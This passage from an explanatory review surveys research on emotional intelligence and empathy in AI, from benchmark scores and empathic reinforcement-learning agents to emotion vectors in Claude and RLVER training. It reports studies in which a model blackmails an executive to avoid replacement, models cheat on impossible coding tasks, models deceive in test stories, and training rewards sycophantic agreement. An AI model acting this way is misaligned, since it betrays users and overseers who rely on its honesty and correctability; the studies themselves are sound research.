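Models have done less well on newer tests. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) tested seven models on sentences about two people, each of whom has an emotion. The model chose from five options for each person. The researchers had filtered the options by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, so telling good news from bad was not enough. GPT-5.5 came first with a macro-F1 of 67.3, roughly 26 points below the level of agreement among people. Macro-F1 combines how often a model is right when it chooses an emotion with how many cases of that emotion it finds, and gives rare and common emotions equal weight. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, was only one point behind GPT-5.5, so general progress in language models seems to have helped little with this task.

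The gap was smaller on a test where models had to work out what people believed, felt and intended in real attempts at persuasion. The best model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, scored 6 percentage points below the best human participant on emotion, according to *PerSo* (2026). Every model found emotion harder than belief or intention. Two small Google models scored 20.5% and 23.25% on emotion, below the 25% expected from guessing. Human annotators also agreed with one another least about emotion.

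*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions with answer keys and 180 conversational tasks, in Chinese and English. Most models did worst on questions about hidden emotions. In one, a wife finds that her husband has been deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and the ex chat so happily and offers to leave them to it. Her words are polite, but the correct answer is anger or dissatisfaction. No model got more than 38.3% of the hidden emotions right in English. The models had to pick the exact label from a list of 62, which is much harder than choosing one of five options.

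The newer results are consistent with those of Schlegel and colleagues, because their tests have harder questions and, where they compare models with people, use a higher standard than the average student, either the best participant or the agreement of several people. Today's models are probably better than most people at giving the textbook answer to an emotional situation, but still worse than careful readers when the signs are subtle.

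### Doubts about the scores

Some models may have seen the questions before. Anyone can download the items of the STEU, the STEM and GEMOK-Blends, and a model trained on them could recall the answers instead of working them out. Outsiders can rarely rule out this problem, called contamination, because companies seldom publish their training data. The scores provide some evidence that memory does not explain the models' lead over people, since the lead is 30 points on the copyrighted GECo Regulation test and 18 to 26 points on the three public ones. But the tests differ in difficulty, and some copyrighted text ends up in training data.

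Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions and answer keys, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new tests. Other participants judged 88% of the new scenarios not highly similar to any original, though they rated many of these moderately similar to one. A model that had only memorised the answers would have struggled to write such tests, but ChatGPT was given the original items to work from. The quality was uneven, as people scored 93% on the new version of the short STEM and 69% on the original, while the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the old one. New questions can also introduce bias. Lv and colleagues used GPT to draft many of their items before experts revised them, which may favour models from the same company.

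The answer key may be wrong, too. In one of Lv and colleagues' items, a bride asks the best man, who has seen the groom behaving promiscuously, whether he has noticed anything suspicious. According to the key, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if serious doubts remain. Plenty of sensible people would tell her to talk to the groom, but the key marks that answer wrong. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes a text whose writer says Teresa thinks his bartenders are only humouring him. The official labels are anger, fear and sadness, but the writer might just as well be amused.

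Defenders of such tests can argue that the answer keys capture something useful, since Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions and how to regulate them seemed warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. But the keys reward the typical answer. A model that predicted joy for everyone who received a job offer would be right about Mira and wrong about Paul, and it would still do well on a test that included few people like Paul.

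One remedy is to have people label their own feelings. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real conversations between eleven people and various chatbots. The participants marked their own changes of mood, and eleven models then tried to predict the marks. This resembles the empathic accuracy method, which Lahnala and colleagues had found missing from language research. Ten of the models had F1 scores between 0.133 and 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other scored 0.106. Partial credit for similar emotions raised the scores to between 0.227 and 0.278. These scores are low, but the list of moods contains near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous", and participants could choose which moments to mark. Without a human reader's score on the same transcripts, it is hard to know how much better anyone could do.

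Culture limits the tests as well. The five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used come from Australia and Switzerland, and the researchers warn that answers considered right there may be wrong elsewhere. Researchers can test in more languages, but the results are hard to interpret. All nine of Lv and colleagues' models, including the American ones, recognised hidden emotions better in Chinese than in English. GPT-5 scored 57.6% in Chinese and 31.9% in English. The team had checked its translations, but it had chosen the 62 labels with Chinese expression in mind, and an accurate translation may not be the word an English speaker would pick. GPT-oss-120B, the open model that labelled texts in eleven languages, scored about 83 in Russian, 54 in English and 43 in Amharic. A shortage of training text might explain the Amharic score but can hardly explain the English one. Differences this large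 probably reflect the tests as well as the models.

Small changes of wording can also make a model answer wrongly. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In a standard puzzle, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the correct answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. That model is long out of date, and current models may not make the same mistake, but high scores on unaltered questions cannot rule it out. Schlegel and colleagues got very similar scores in ten runs, but they used the same questions each time, so they tested consistency and not whether changing the details would lower the scores.

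Finally, a model may choose the right answer on a test and make little use of it in conversation. Even tests of how to respond often involve no conversation. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) describes EmoBench, a widely used benchmark in which the model selects a supportive reply or a course of action. When Lv and colleagues had the models write replies, the ranking changed. GPT-5 had the second-highest score on the English questions with answer keys but came eighth of nine in English conversation. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first in conversation despite scoring lower than GPT-5 on the questions. In one Chinese conversation, a woman said her husband had come home late for their anniversary dinner, without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered several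 solutions. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, noticed the contrast between the two occasions, which was what had hurt her.

GPT-5 may have understood the contrast but lost because of its style, since the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was instructed to penalise lists and formal structure. Gemini was also one of the nine contestants. Separate evidence comes from *AttuneBench*, in which the users themselves chose between replies. Lubrano and colleagues found that a model's skill at naming a user's emotions was largely independent of its skill at predicting which reply the user would prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting preferences, but it picked the preferred reply of a pair only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the eleven models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the user.

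## Sharing what another person feels

A program can predict that the job offer will please Mira and upset Paul while its own state stays the same. Affective empathy also requires that state to change. Engineers have tried to produce such a change in animated characters, simulated robots and language models, but they disagree about what sort of state a machine would need.

### Copying a perceived emotion

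In Preston and de Waal's perception-action model, perceiving an emotion activates the observer's own representation of it. Nilay Yalçin and Steve DiPaola, of Simon Fraser University in Canada, adapted the model for animated characters. Zhu and Luo (2023) describe the components of this adaptation in *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design*. One part recognises the user's emotion, a second represents an emotion inside the character, and a third expresses it. A fourth regulates the representation according to the character's mood, personality and relationship to the user. Appraisal and theory of mind form a level above these parts.

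Suppose, as an invented example, that a character stores its mood as a number from −1 (miserable) to 1 (delighted). Its mood is 0.4 when a user sits down, and the program rates the user's face and voice at −0.8. If the rule moves the character's mood a quarter of the way towards the user's, the mood drops by 0.3 to 0.1, and the smile fades. Regulation changes the fraction, perhaps to a half for an old friend and a tenth for a stranger. The middle step, updating a stored mood, lets the program do more than copy the user's frown. The mood can also affect the character's voice and choice of words, and it can last after the user has cheered up.

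Yalçin and DiPaola tested a character called M-Path on people in 2019. Lim and Yalçin report that its facial expressions alone conveyed affective empathy, and that adding words did not significantly strengthen the impression. But this result is about how the character came across, so a character that copied faces directly, with no mood behind them, might have done just as well.

Neuroscientists also dispute how much of shared feeling in people is explained by copying. According to Zhu and Luo, some attribute shared feeling to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to one's own experience and to someone else's. Others think these cells only represent the other person's state, and that a brain region called the insula must connect it to the observer's own. The insula monitors the body's condition, including pain and heat. If the second group is right, a mood stored as a number leaves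 out part of shared feeling, because nothing happens to the character when the number falls.

### Adding another's reward to one's own

A different approach dispenses with emotions and changes what the system is trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a program (usually called an agent) learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and normally only its own reward counts. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, gave the agent a second calculation. At every step, the program constructs a version of the scene in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped places. It then uses what the agent has learned about its own rewards to estimate how good the neighbour's place is. The two estimates combine as follows:

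empathic value = β × own value + (1 − β) × value of the other's place

The researchers call β selfishness. At 1 the agent is an ordinary one, and at 0 it works only for its neighbour.

One of their test worlds contains a robot, a human and nine batteries. The first battery that either of them collects is worth 1.0 to its owner, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Imagine that the robot already has four, the human has none, and one battery is left within reach of both. Taking it would give the robot 0.6, and leaving it would give the human 1.0. Ignoring later rewards, the choice depends on β:

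| Selfishness (β) | Value of taking the battery | Value of leaving it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Take |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Take |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Leave |

The switch comes at a selfishness (β) of 0.625. In the actual experiment, the robot and the human split the batteries most equally when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human, who was only wandering at random.

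The other test world had a robot and a cat in a room. Either could harm the other in a collision, depending on which side each came from. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500. A harmed cat left the room, and since the cat was the only danger, a selfish robot did well by running into it. Robots with lower selfishness harmed the cat less often. They took longer to learn and survived less well while learning, but they eventually found ways to stay in operation and leave the cat alone.

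Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they programmed the robot by hand to put itself in the cat's place, and that the program knew where the cat was even when the robot could not see it. Swapping places also means that the robot judges the other's situation by its own standards. A robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. In the same way, a system with Mira's goals would congratulate Paul on his job offer. *EMOTE* (2023) combines the learning agent's own reward with an estimate of the rewards that would explain the other agent's behaviour. In one of its tests, the other agent is behind a door that only the learning agent can open, and opening it leaves the learning agent worse off.

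None of these agents has a condition of its own that worsens when its neighbour is harmed. The robot avoids the cat because a formula gives the cat's prospects some weight, which is closer to empathic concern than to shared feeling. Bussmann and colleagues separate estimating the other's situation, which they call empathy, from deciding how much it should count, which they call ethics. In their system, a programmer makes the ethical decision by choosing β.

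### Machines with something to lose

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neurologist whose patients had influenced Picard, proposed a more radical design in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it can survive. Man and Damasio wanted robots that have to do the same, with soft bodies full of sensors, so that events would be good or bad for the robot itself. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including both men, applied the idea to empathy in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They argued that a machine that reads and performs emotions but has no feelings at stake resembles a sociopath, and that it must be vulnerable itself before it can be fully empathic. Neither paper reports a working robot.

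In 2015, Lim had built something simpler with Hiroshi Okuno, a robot with an "artificial insula" that people taught through praise, prohibition and comfort. Lim and Yalçin explain the idea with a robot that shows a red light when its battery is low. Instead of wiring the battery directly to the light, an engineer can send several problems, such as a low battery or a stuck wheel, through one hub that marks them all as bad and produces the same response. They concede that this falls short of feeling. Nobody supposes that a robot vacuum cleaner feels bad when it returns to its charger with a low battery.

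*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests the idea in simulation. The setup is based on a study by de Waal in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version, one agent (the Possessor) has food and another (the Partner) can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low at every step. The Possessor can eat the food, which restores its own energy, or pass it, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

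Each agent has a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from the state it needs. With the researchers' settings, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and the Possessor earns reward by reducing it. To couple the two agents, Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is low. If the Possessor passes the food, it has a one in ten chance of becoming low itself, so its own expected drive rises to about 0.35. A lower total is better.

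| Action | Possessor's drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Passing food is a better choice than eating it only when the Possessor has the coupling. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, training each twenty times. The Possessor with neither coupling nor information about the Partner hardly ever passed food. One that could observe the Partner's energy, which the researchers call cognitive empathy, but had no coupling did no better. A Possessor with coupling but no view of the Partner kept both agents going by passing food constantly, whether or not the Partner needed it. With both coupling and a view of the Partner, the Possessor passed food mainly when the Partner was low on energy. Yoshida and Man had already reported in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic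 States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) that only coupled agents helped.

Observation alone failed because the uncoupled Possessor's reward did not depend on the Partner's drive at all. The researchers had worked out beforehand that eating was always best for the Possessor, and information about the Partner could not have changed that. The experiment clearly shows that, as with the torturer, knowing about a need does not supply a motive to meet it. It does not establish that coupling is the only motive that would work. Mathematically, the coupling is much the same weighted sum as in the robot-and-cat experiment.

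The homeostatic version adds vulnerability, which Yoshida and Man define as a cycle in which damage makes an agent less able to look after itself. In their most elaborate world, two agents move freely around a field, but an agent gets stuck if its energy falls below a certain level or, occasionally, because of an accident. Coupled agents learned to fetch food and carry it to a stuck partner.

A real animal cannot read another's energy level directly, so the researchers also had the Possessor infer it. Each agent's internal state produced a visible "expression", a set of five numbers. The Possessor learned to infer its own state from its expressions, then applied the same decoding to the Partner's. In a version where the Possessor had to walk back and forth with the food, pairs with coupling, observation and a trained decoder lasted about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average, while pairs in which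 the Possessor only observed lasted about 350. Coupled pairs survived well over 1,000 steps even with an untrained decoder, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

The decoding works because both agents express their states in exactly the same way. A robot doesn't express its states as a grieving woman does, so it can't use its own expressions to interpret hers. A low battery may resemble hunger, but it is hard to think of anything in a robot that would resemble losing a father.

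Coupling may also motivate an agent to relieve its own distress rather than to help. Batson could tell concern from personal distress because some of his participants were free to leave, but Yoshida and Man's agents never were. If an agent rewarded for lowering its total drive could switch off the coupling, it would gain by doing so just when the Partner was most in need. That motive is personal distress, and nobody has shown that these agents have concern. Lim and Yalçin raise the more alarming possibility that a machine built to reduce its own pain might act against whatever causes that pain, including a person who came to it for sympathy. They also ask whether anyone should build a machine that can suffer.

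### Representing others as oneself

Language models have no body to maintain. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried instead to change how a model represents other people. They took the idea from brain research in which responses to one's own distress and to someone else's overlapped more in extremely altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits. They hoped that more overlap would make models less deceptive.

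As a language model processes text, each layer calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in who they were about. In one sentence, "you" want to steal an object and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. They ran both sentences through the model, measured the average squared difference between their activations in one layer, and fine-tuned the model to reduce this difference.

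The test was a story in which one room holds an expensive object and another holds a cheap one. The model and a burglar called Bob both want the expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks the model where to look. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | After a request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
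| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability fell slightly in the two larger models. Too much overlap could also leave a model unable to distinguish itself from Bob, which would be contagion at best. To check this, the researchers gave the models a story in which Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. Two models still answered correctly every time, and the third 95% of the time.

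The training carried over unevenly to new stories. In a treasure hunt, deception disappeared in the two larger models but stayed at almost 100% in Mistral. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral still deceived 59% of the time. Mistral's figures may depend on details of the set-up. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that its deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. Carauleanu and colleagues leave realistic tasks and models that hide their intentions over long periods for future work. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

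Even if the effect is solid, it may have little to do with empathy. A model that suggests a room to itself will name the one with the expensive object. If training makes the model process Bob's case in the same way, it will name that room to Bob too. None of this involves Bob's feelings, whereas the brain studies were about distress and pain. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 percentage points even though the overall measure of overlap did not change in one of the two kinds of layer examined.

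Their second experiment strengthens the doubt. One simulated agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a second agent, which did not know, followed it. The researchers rewarded the first agent for leading its follower into a trap, then trained it for overlap, and it came to behave much like an honest agent. But they measured overlap here by comparing the agent's activations with the follower in view and out of view. An agent that ignored its follower would get a perfect score, and it could still head straight for the goal as an honest agent would.

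### Emotion representations inside language models

Nobody designed the language models behind today's chatbots to have emotional states, but representing emotions would help them predict human writing, since a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these representations. Its researchers work at Anthropic and examined the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5.

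The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's activations as it processed each story and averaged them for each emotion. They then subtracted the average for all the emotions from each emotion's average, and removed patterns that were common in neutral text. This gave them a list of numbers for each emotion, called a vector. The more closely the activations at some point in a text match the vector for fear, the more strongly the concept of fear is present there.

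The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said their pain had gone after taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the vector for "terrified" became much more active in the later layers, even though the user reported feeling great.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations as it wrote, which is called steering. In one test, the model played an office assistant that learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it equally towards "calm" reduced it to zero. When steered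 strongly towards anger, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail.

Steering also affected how the model treated users. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model by default politely suggested that these were coincidences. With the "loving" vector turned up, it called the paintings a gift. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, steering towards desperation made the model cheat far more often, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote. So the emotional tone of a reply can be a poor guide to the representations that influenced it.

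Other teams have found similar representations in smaller models, with less tidy results:

- *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, and found that stronger steering produced more of the intended emotion.
- *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that steering worked across languages, but with average shifts of about 50% in Hindi and over 80% in German plays.
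- In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which texts had been steered agreed that the tone had changed as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled swearing.
- *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) adapted Anthropic's method and found that steering a Chinese model, Qwen, brought up Chinese words.

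These vectors may be the best candidates so far for a state that could come to match another person's. Affective empathy would require Claude's state to follow the user's, and sometimes it seems to. When a user wrote that their dog had died that morning, the "sad" vector was active just before the reply began. But Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone, such as one from a user who was ignoring chest pains. Across these, the emotion vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had almost no relation to their activity just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match). The "loving" vector rose in all eight cases. When an excited user wrote a message full of exclamation marks, "happy" was active in both the message and Claude's reply, while "calm" was active only in the reply.

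This resembles the calm surgeon more than the friend who is too upset to help. The model also distinguishes between the two parties, as de Vignemont and Singer's definition requires. It has one set of representations for the speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated, for the other party's. But neither set is specific to Claude. The researchers found nearly the same representations when they replaced the user and the assistant with two invented people, so Claude's "sadness" about the dog may be the same kind of thing as the sadness of a character in a story it is writing.

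The study does not settle whether Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by these representations, and they say explicitly that this does not imply subjective experience. The same method, they add, could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which a language model presumably does not have. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* suggests that such research could clarify what emotions do for human beings, but this too is about function. Steering shows that a representation has effects. Whether that is evidence of feeling depends on whether one thinks a feeling is just a state with the right effects or something that needs a living body, and more experiments of the same kind are unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

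Unlike a mood, the vectors also follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words being processed or about to come, and can fade within a sentence. The researchers trained a detector to find a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker. It seemed to work on their own dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They do not rule out a lasting state that their method would miss. The model can also recover the emotion by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation, so it does not have to have been sad between messages to answer the woman's fifth message as one from someone whose father has died.

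## Training language models to respond with empathy

Steering changes a model's replies only while someone is adding numbers to its activations. To make a lasting change, developers train the model, either on example replies to copy or with rewards for replies that score well.

### Copying example replies

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, the best-known collection of training examples. The researchers hired 810 American crowd workers and put them in pairs. Each worker chose an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", and wrote a few sentences about a time they had felt that way. They then talked about it with their partner, who saw neither the word nor the description and had to work out the feeling from the conversation. This produced 24,850 conversations, averaging about four messages each and spread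 fairly evenly over 32 emotions.

Rashkin and colleagues used the conversations in two kinds of system. The first picked the best match from a stock of existing replies. Raters gave its choices 2.82 out of 5 for empathy when the stock came from the forum site Reddit and 3.45 when it came from EmpatheticDialogues. The second kind wrote its own replies. It had learned from 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, and about an hour of fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues raised its rating from 2.31 to 3.25. Raters gave the human listeners' replies 4.19.

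The researchers also used a classifier to guess the emotion in each message and added the guess to the front of the message. This raised the rating of one of the stronger systems from 3.71 to 3.93. But the same system did at least as well, at 4.03, when the added word was a topic chosen by a classifier trained on newsgroup posts. The improvement may therefore not have come from recognising the emotion.

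The systems learned the listeners' habits along with their sympathy. In conversations labelled "sad" or "devastated", listeners' most common words were "sorry", "oh" and "hear". Such phrases are awful when they don't fit. When told that someone had come to the user's door with a gun, one version of the system replied, "I'm glad to hear that."

A model trained to copy human replies favours stock phrases because each is more common than any one specific reply. Suppose 100 listeners hear that a woman's father has died. Twenty write "I'm so sorry to hear that", and the other eighty each write something different, specific to what she has told them. A model that learns these frequencies exactly will give the stock phrase a probability of 20% and each of the other replies 1%. If the software always picks the most probable reply, it will always use the stock phrase, although eighty of the listeners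 did not. Picking replies at random in proportion to their probability would help, but the specific replies are also harder to learn. A remark about reaching for the phone suits one bereaved woman, while "I'm so sorry to hear that" suits thousands of conversations, and the model learns to give it a higher probability each time it appears in them.

A later dataset, ESConv, from *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), records what the supporter is trying to do as well as the words of the conversation. The supporters were crowd workers with some training. According to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional-support systems, the people seeking help described their problem and emotions in a survey beforehand, gave feedback during and after the conversation, and reported how strong the emotion was at the end. According to *FiSMiness* (2025),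 the framework divides support into exploration, comforting and action, and each of the supporter's messages is labelled with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting the person's feelings or making a suggestion.

A system trained on these labels can choose a strategy first and then write a reply to match, which makes it less likely to offer condolences when a question would be more useful. However, the labels record what a supporter did, which may not have been the best choice. They also don't track the seeker's emotion from one message to the next. *TransESC* (2023) needed that information and had to use software to guess it.

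Imitating people can even make a newer model worse. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on human replies from EmpatheticDialogues. Its score on EQ-Bench3, an emotional-intelligence test that another language model grades from 0 to 100, fell from 60.1 to 38.2. Fine-tuning on replies by GPT-4o-mini instead lowered the score only to 58.8. Messages in EmpatheticDialogues average about 15 words, and EQ-Bench3 presents complicated social situations, so some of the drop may reflect shorter replies. But crowd workers' conversations with strangers were also unlikely to be the best examples for a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

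### Rewarding a better mood in a simulated user

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and asking real people for thousands of scores is slow. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent therefore used a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a problem. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as SAGE, a test of other language models. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, July 2025) turned the test into a training method.

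Before a conversation starts, a language model creates a simulated user. It receives an age, three character traits and three remarks the person might make to friends, and fills in a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story with a timeline, a conflict and the solutions the person has already tried. The simulated user's stated goal is a heart-to-heart talk, but it also has one of eight intentions that it must not reveal, such as being listened to, getting useful advice or receiving sincere praise for something specific. The background story also sets out which kinds of reply will improve or worsen the user's mood, and therefore fixes much of the marking scheme in advance.

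The simulator keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100. After each reply from the model in training, the simulator answers a fixed series of questions about what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the goal and the hidden intention, and what the person would think and feel. It then changes the score by up to 10 points in either direction and writes the user's next message in a matching tone. If the score reaches 100, the user says thank you and goodbye. The conversation also ends if the score falls to 0 or the turns run out. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

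In an invented example, the simulated user is Helen, a dry-humoured accountant whose father has just died. She looked after him for two years while her brother stayed away. Her hidden intention is to be praised for what she did. The model in training receives these details only if they come up in the conversation, and the score starts at 50.

| What the model's reply does | Why the score moves | Change | Score |
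|---|---|---|---|
| Offers condolences and says it is there for her | Kind, but it could be for anyone | −2 | 48 |
| Recommends a grief counsellor and regular sleep | She did not ask for advice | −7 | 41 |
| Asks what the last few months were like | She can talk about caring for him | +4 | 45 |
| Says that moving her desk into his room, so he never woke up alone, was a loving thing to do | It praises something she actually did | +9 | 54 |
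| Asks what they talked about in there | It stays with what matters to her | +8 | 62 |

The reward is 0.62. The question about the last few months gained only four points, but without it Helen would not have mentioned the desk, and the model could not have praised her for it. Because the reward depends on how the conversation ends, training can reinforce a question that helps later in the conversation, which training on one reply at a time cannot do directly.

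Wang, Ma and colleagues tried two standard algorithms for training the model with these rewards. GRPO runs the same scenario four times and compares each reward with the group's average. If the four conversations with Helen earned 0.62, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.28, the average would be 0.45, so GRPO would reinforce the first two and discourage the others. PPO instead compares the reward with a prediction from a second network.

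The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 new ones. Conversations lasted at most ten turns according to the main text, though an appendix gives a fixed length of eight. Some versions of the model had to write out reasoning about the user's feelings and how to respond before each reply, and received no reward if they left this out. The table shows average final scores. Conversations that reached 100 count as successes, and those that ended below 10 count as failures.

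| Model | Emotional support | Successes | Failures | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
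| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version gained 66 points on emotional support and nearly matched much larger models. On everyday chat, which was not part of its training, it gained 24 points but still scored about 20 points below them. The training seems to have taught it a particular kind of conversation more than a general ability to put people in a good mood. It did little harm to other skills, since scores in mathematics, programming and following instructions all changed by less than two points.

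Written reasoning made a large difference with PPO and a small one with GRPO. Without it, models tended to fall back on safe lines such as "I'm here for you", so reinforcement learning alone does not remove stock phrases. Reasoning mattered even more when the researchers trained models with stricter simulated users, who revealed less and rewarded only replies that met their aims. In that setting, the model with reasoning scored 66.4 on the usual emotional-support test, and the one without scored 19.8. Models trained with easier users did better than those trained with stricter ones, even when tested on the stricter ones. According to the researchers, a weak model rarely pleases a strict user at first, so it has few successes to learn from.

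The style of the replies also changed. DeepSeek-V3, the language model that simulated the users, labelled the strategies in each reply. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Early in training, almost every strategy, including the empathetic ones, lowered the user's score on average. By the end of the best run, even advice raised the score, which suggests the trained model had become better at timing its advice.

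Some of what the model learned is less admirable. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the hidden intention was to have the other person agree that the user was not at fault. The model received a higher reward for agreeing, whether or not the user was to blame, which is close to rewarding sycophancy.

### How verifiable the reward is

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The word "verifiable" comes from training in mathematics and programming, where software can compare a model's answer with the correct one or run its code. Wang, Ma and colleagues use it because every change in the emotion score follows from set reasoning steps, which the simulator writes down. Someone who doubts a score can read the reasons for it, which is an advantage over a grader that outputs only a number. But "inspectable" would be a more accurate word, because there is no correct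 answer to check those reasons against. If the simulator takes seven points off for mentioning a grief counsellor, nobody can prove that Helen would have minded.

By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in both training and testing, with the same eight hidden intentions. The test scenarios were new, but because the same model played the users, a high score could mean either that the trained model had learned to respond with empathy or that it had learned to write replies DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. The higher scores did not come simply from writing longer replies.

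The main evidence for trusting the simulator comes from Zhang and colleagues. They compared its emotion scores with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a helper understands and respects a client, and found a correlation of 0.82. The correlation with ratings of the conversations was 0.79. But DeepSeek-V3 supplied these ratings as well as the emotion scores, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. For the questionnaire, it judged how well the simulated user's private thoughts, which it had also written, fitted twelve statements. The results show that the simulator is consistent, but not that it represents people accurately.

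When GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5 replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user in SAGE, the ranking of ten models stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The scores therefore don't depend only on the peculiarities of DeepSeek-V3, although language models may share some mistaken ideas about what people find comforting. This check also doesn't cover the model that RLVER produced, because practising on SAGE might have inflated that model's score, and the ten ranked models had presumably never practised on it.

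In the last check, four people read 100 excerpts and decided whether the user's mood should go up or down. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. They also read the simulator's written thoughts and predicted changes, and found them reasonable 89.5% of the time. This is the strongest evidence for the simulator because the judgments came from people, although they too were guessing about a fictional user.

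The released RLVER model did less well when Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, tested it on EQ-Bench3. It scored 61.8, while Qwen2.5-7B had scored 60.1 before any such training and as high as 61.6 in repeated runs. Points on EQ-Bench3 and SAGE are not equivalent, but a model that had nearly caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro at supporting people might have been expected to gain more than 1.7 points. It probably learned something real about supportive conversation, along with a good deal about how to score well with one simulator.

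### Scoring more than one side of the exchange

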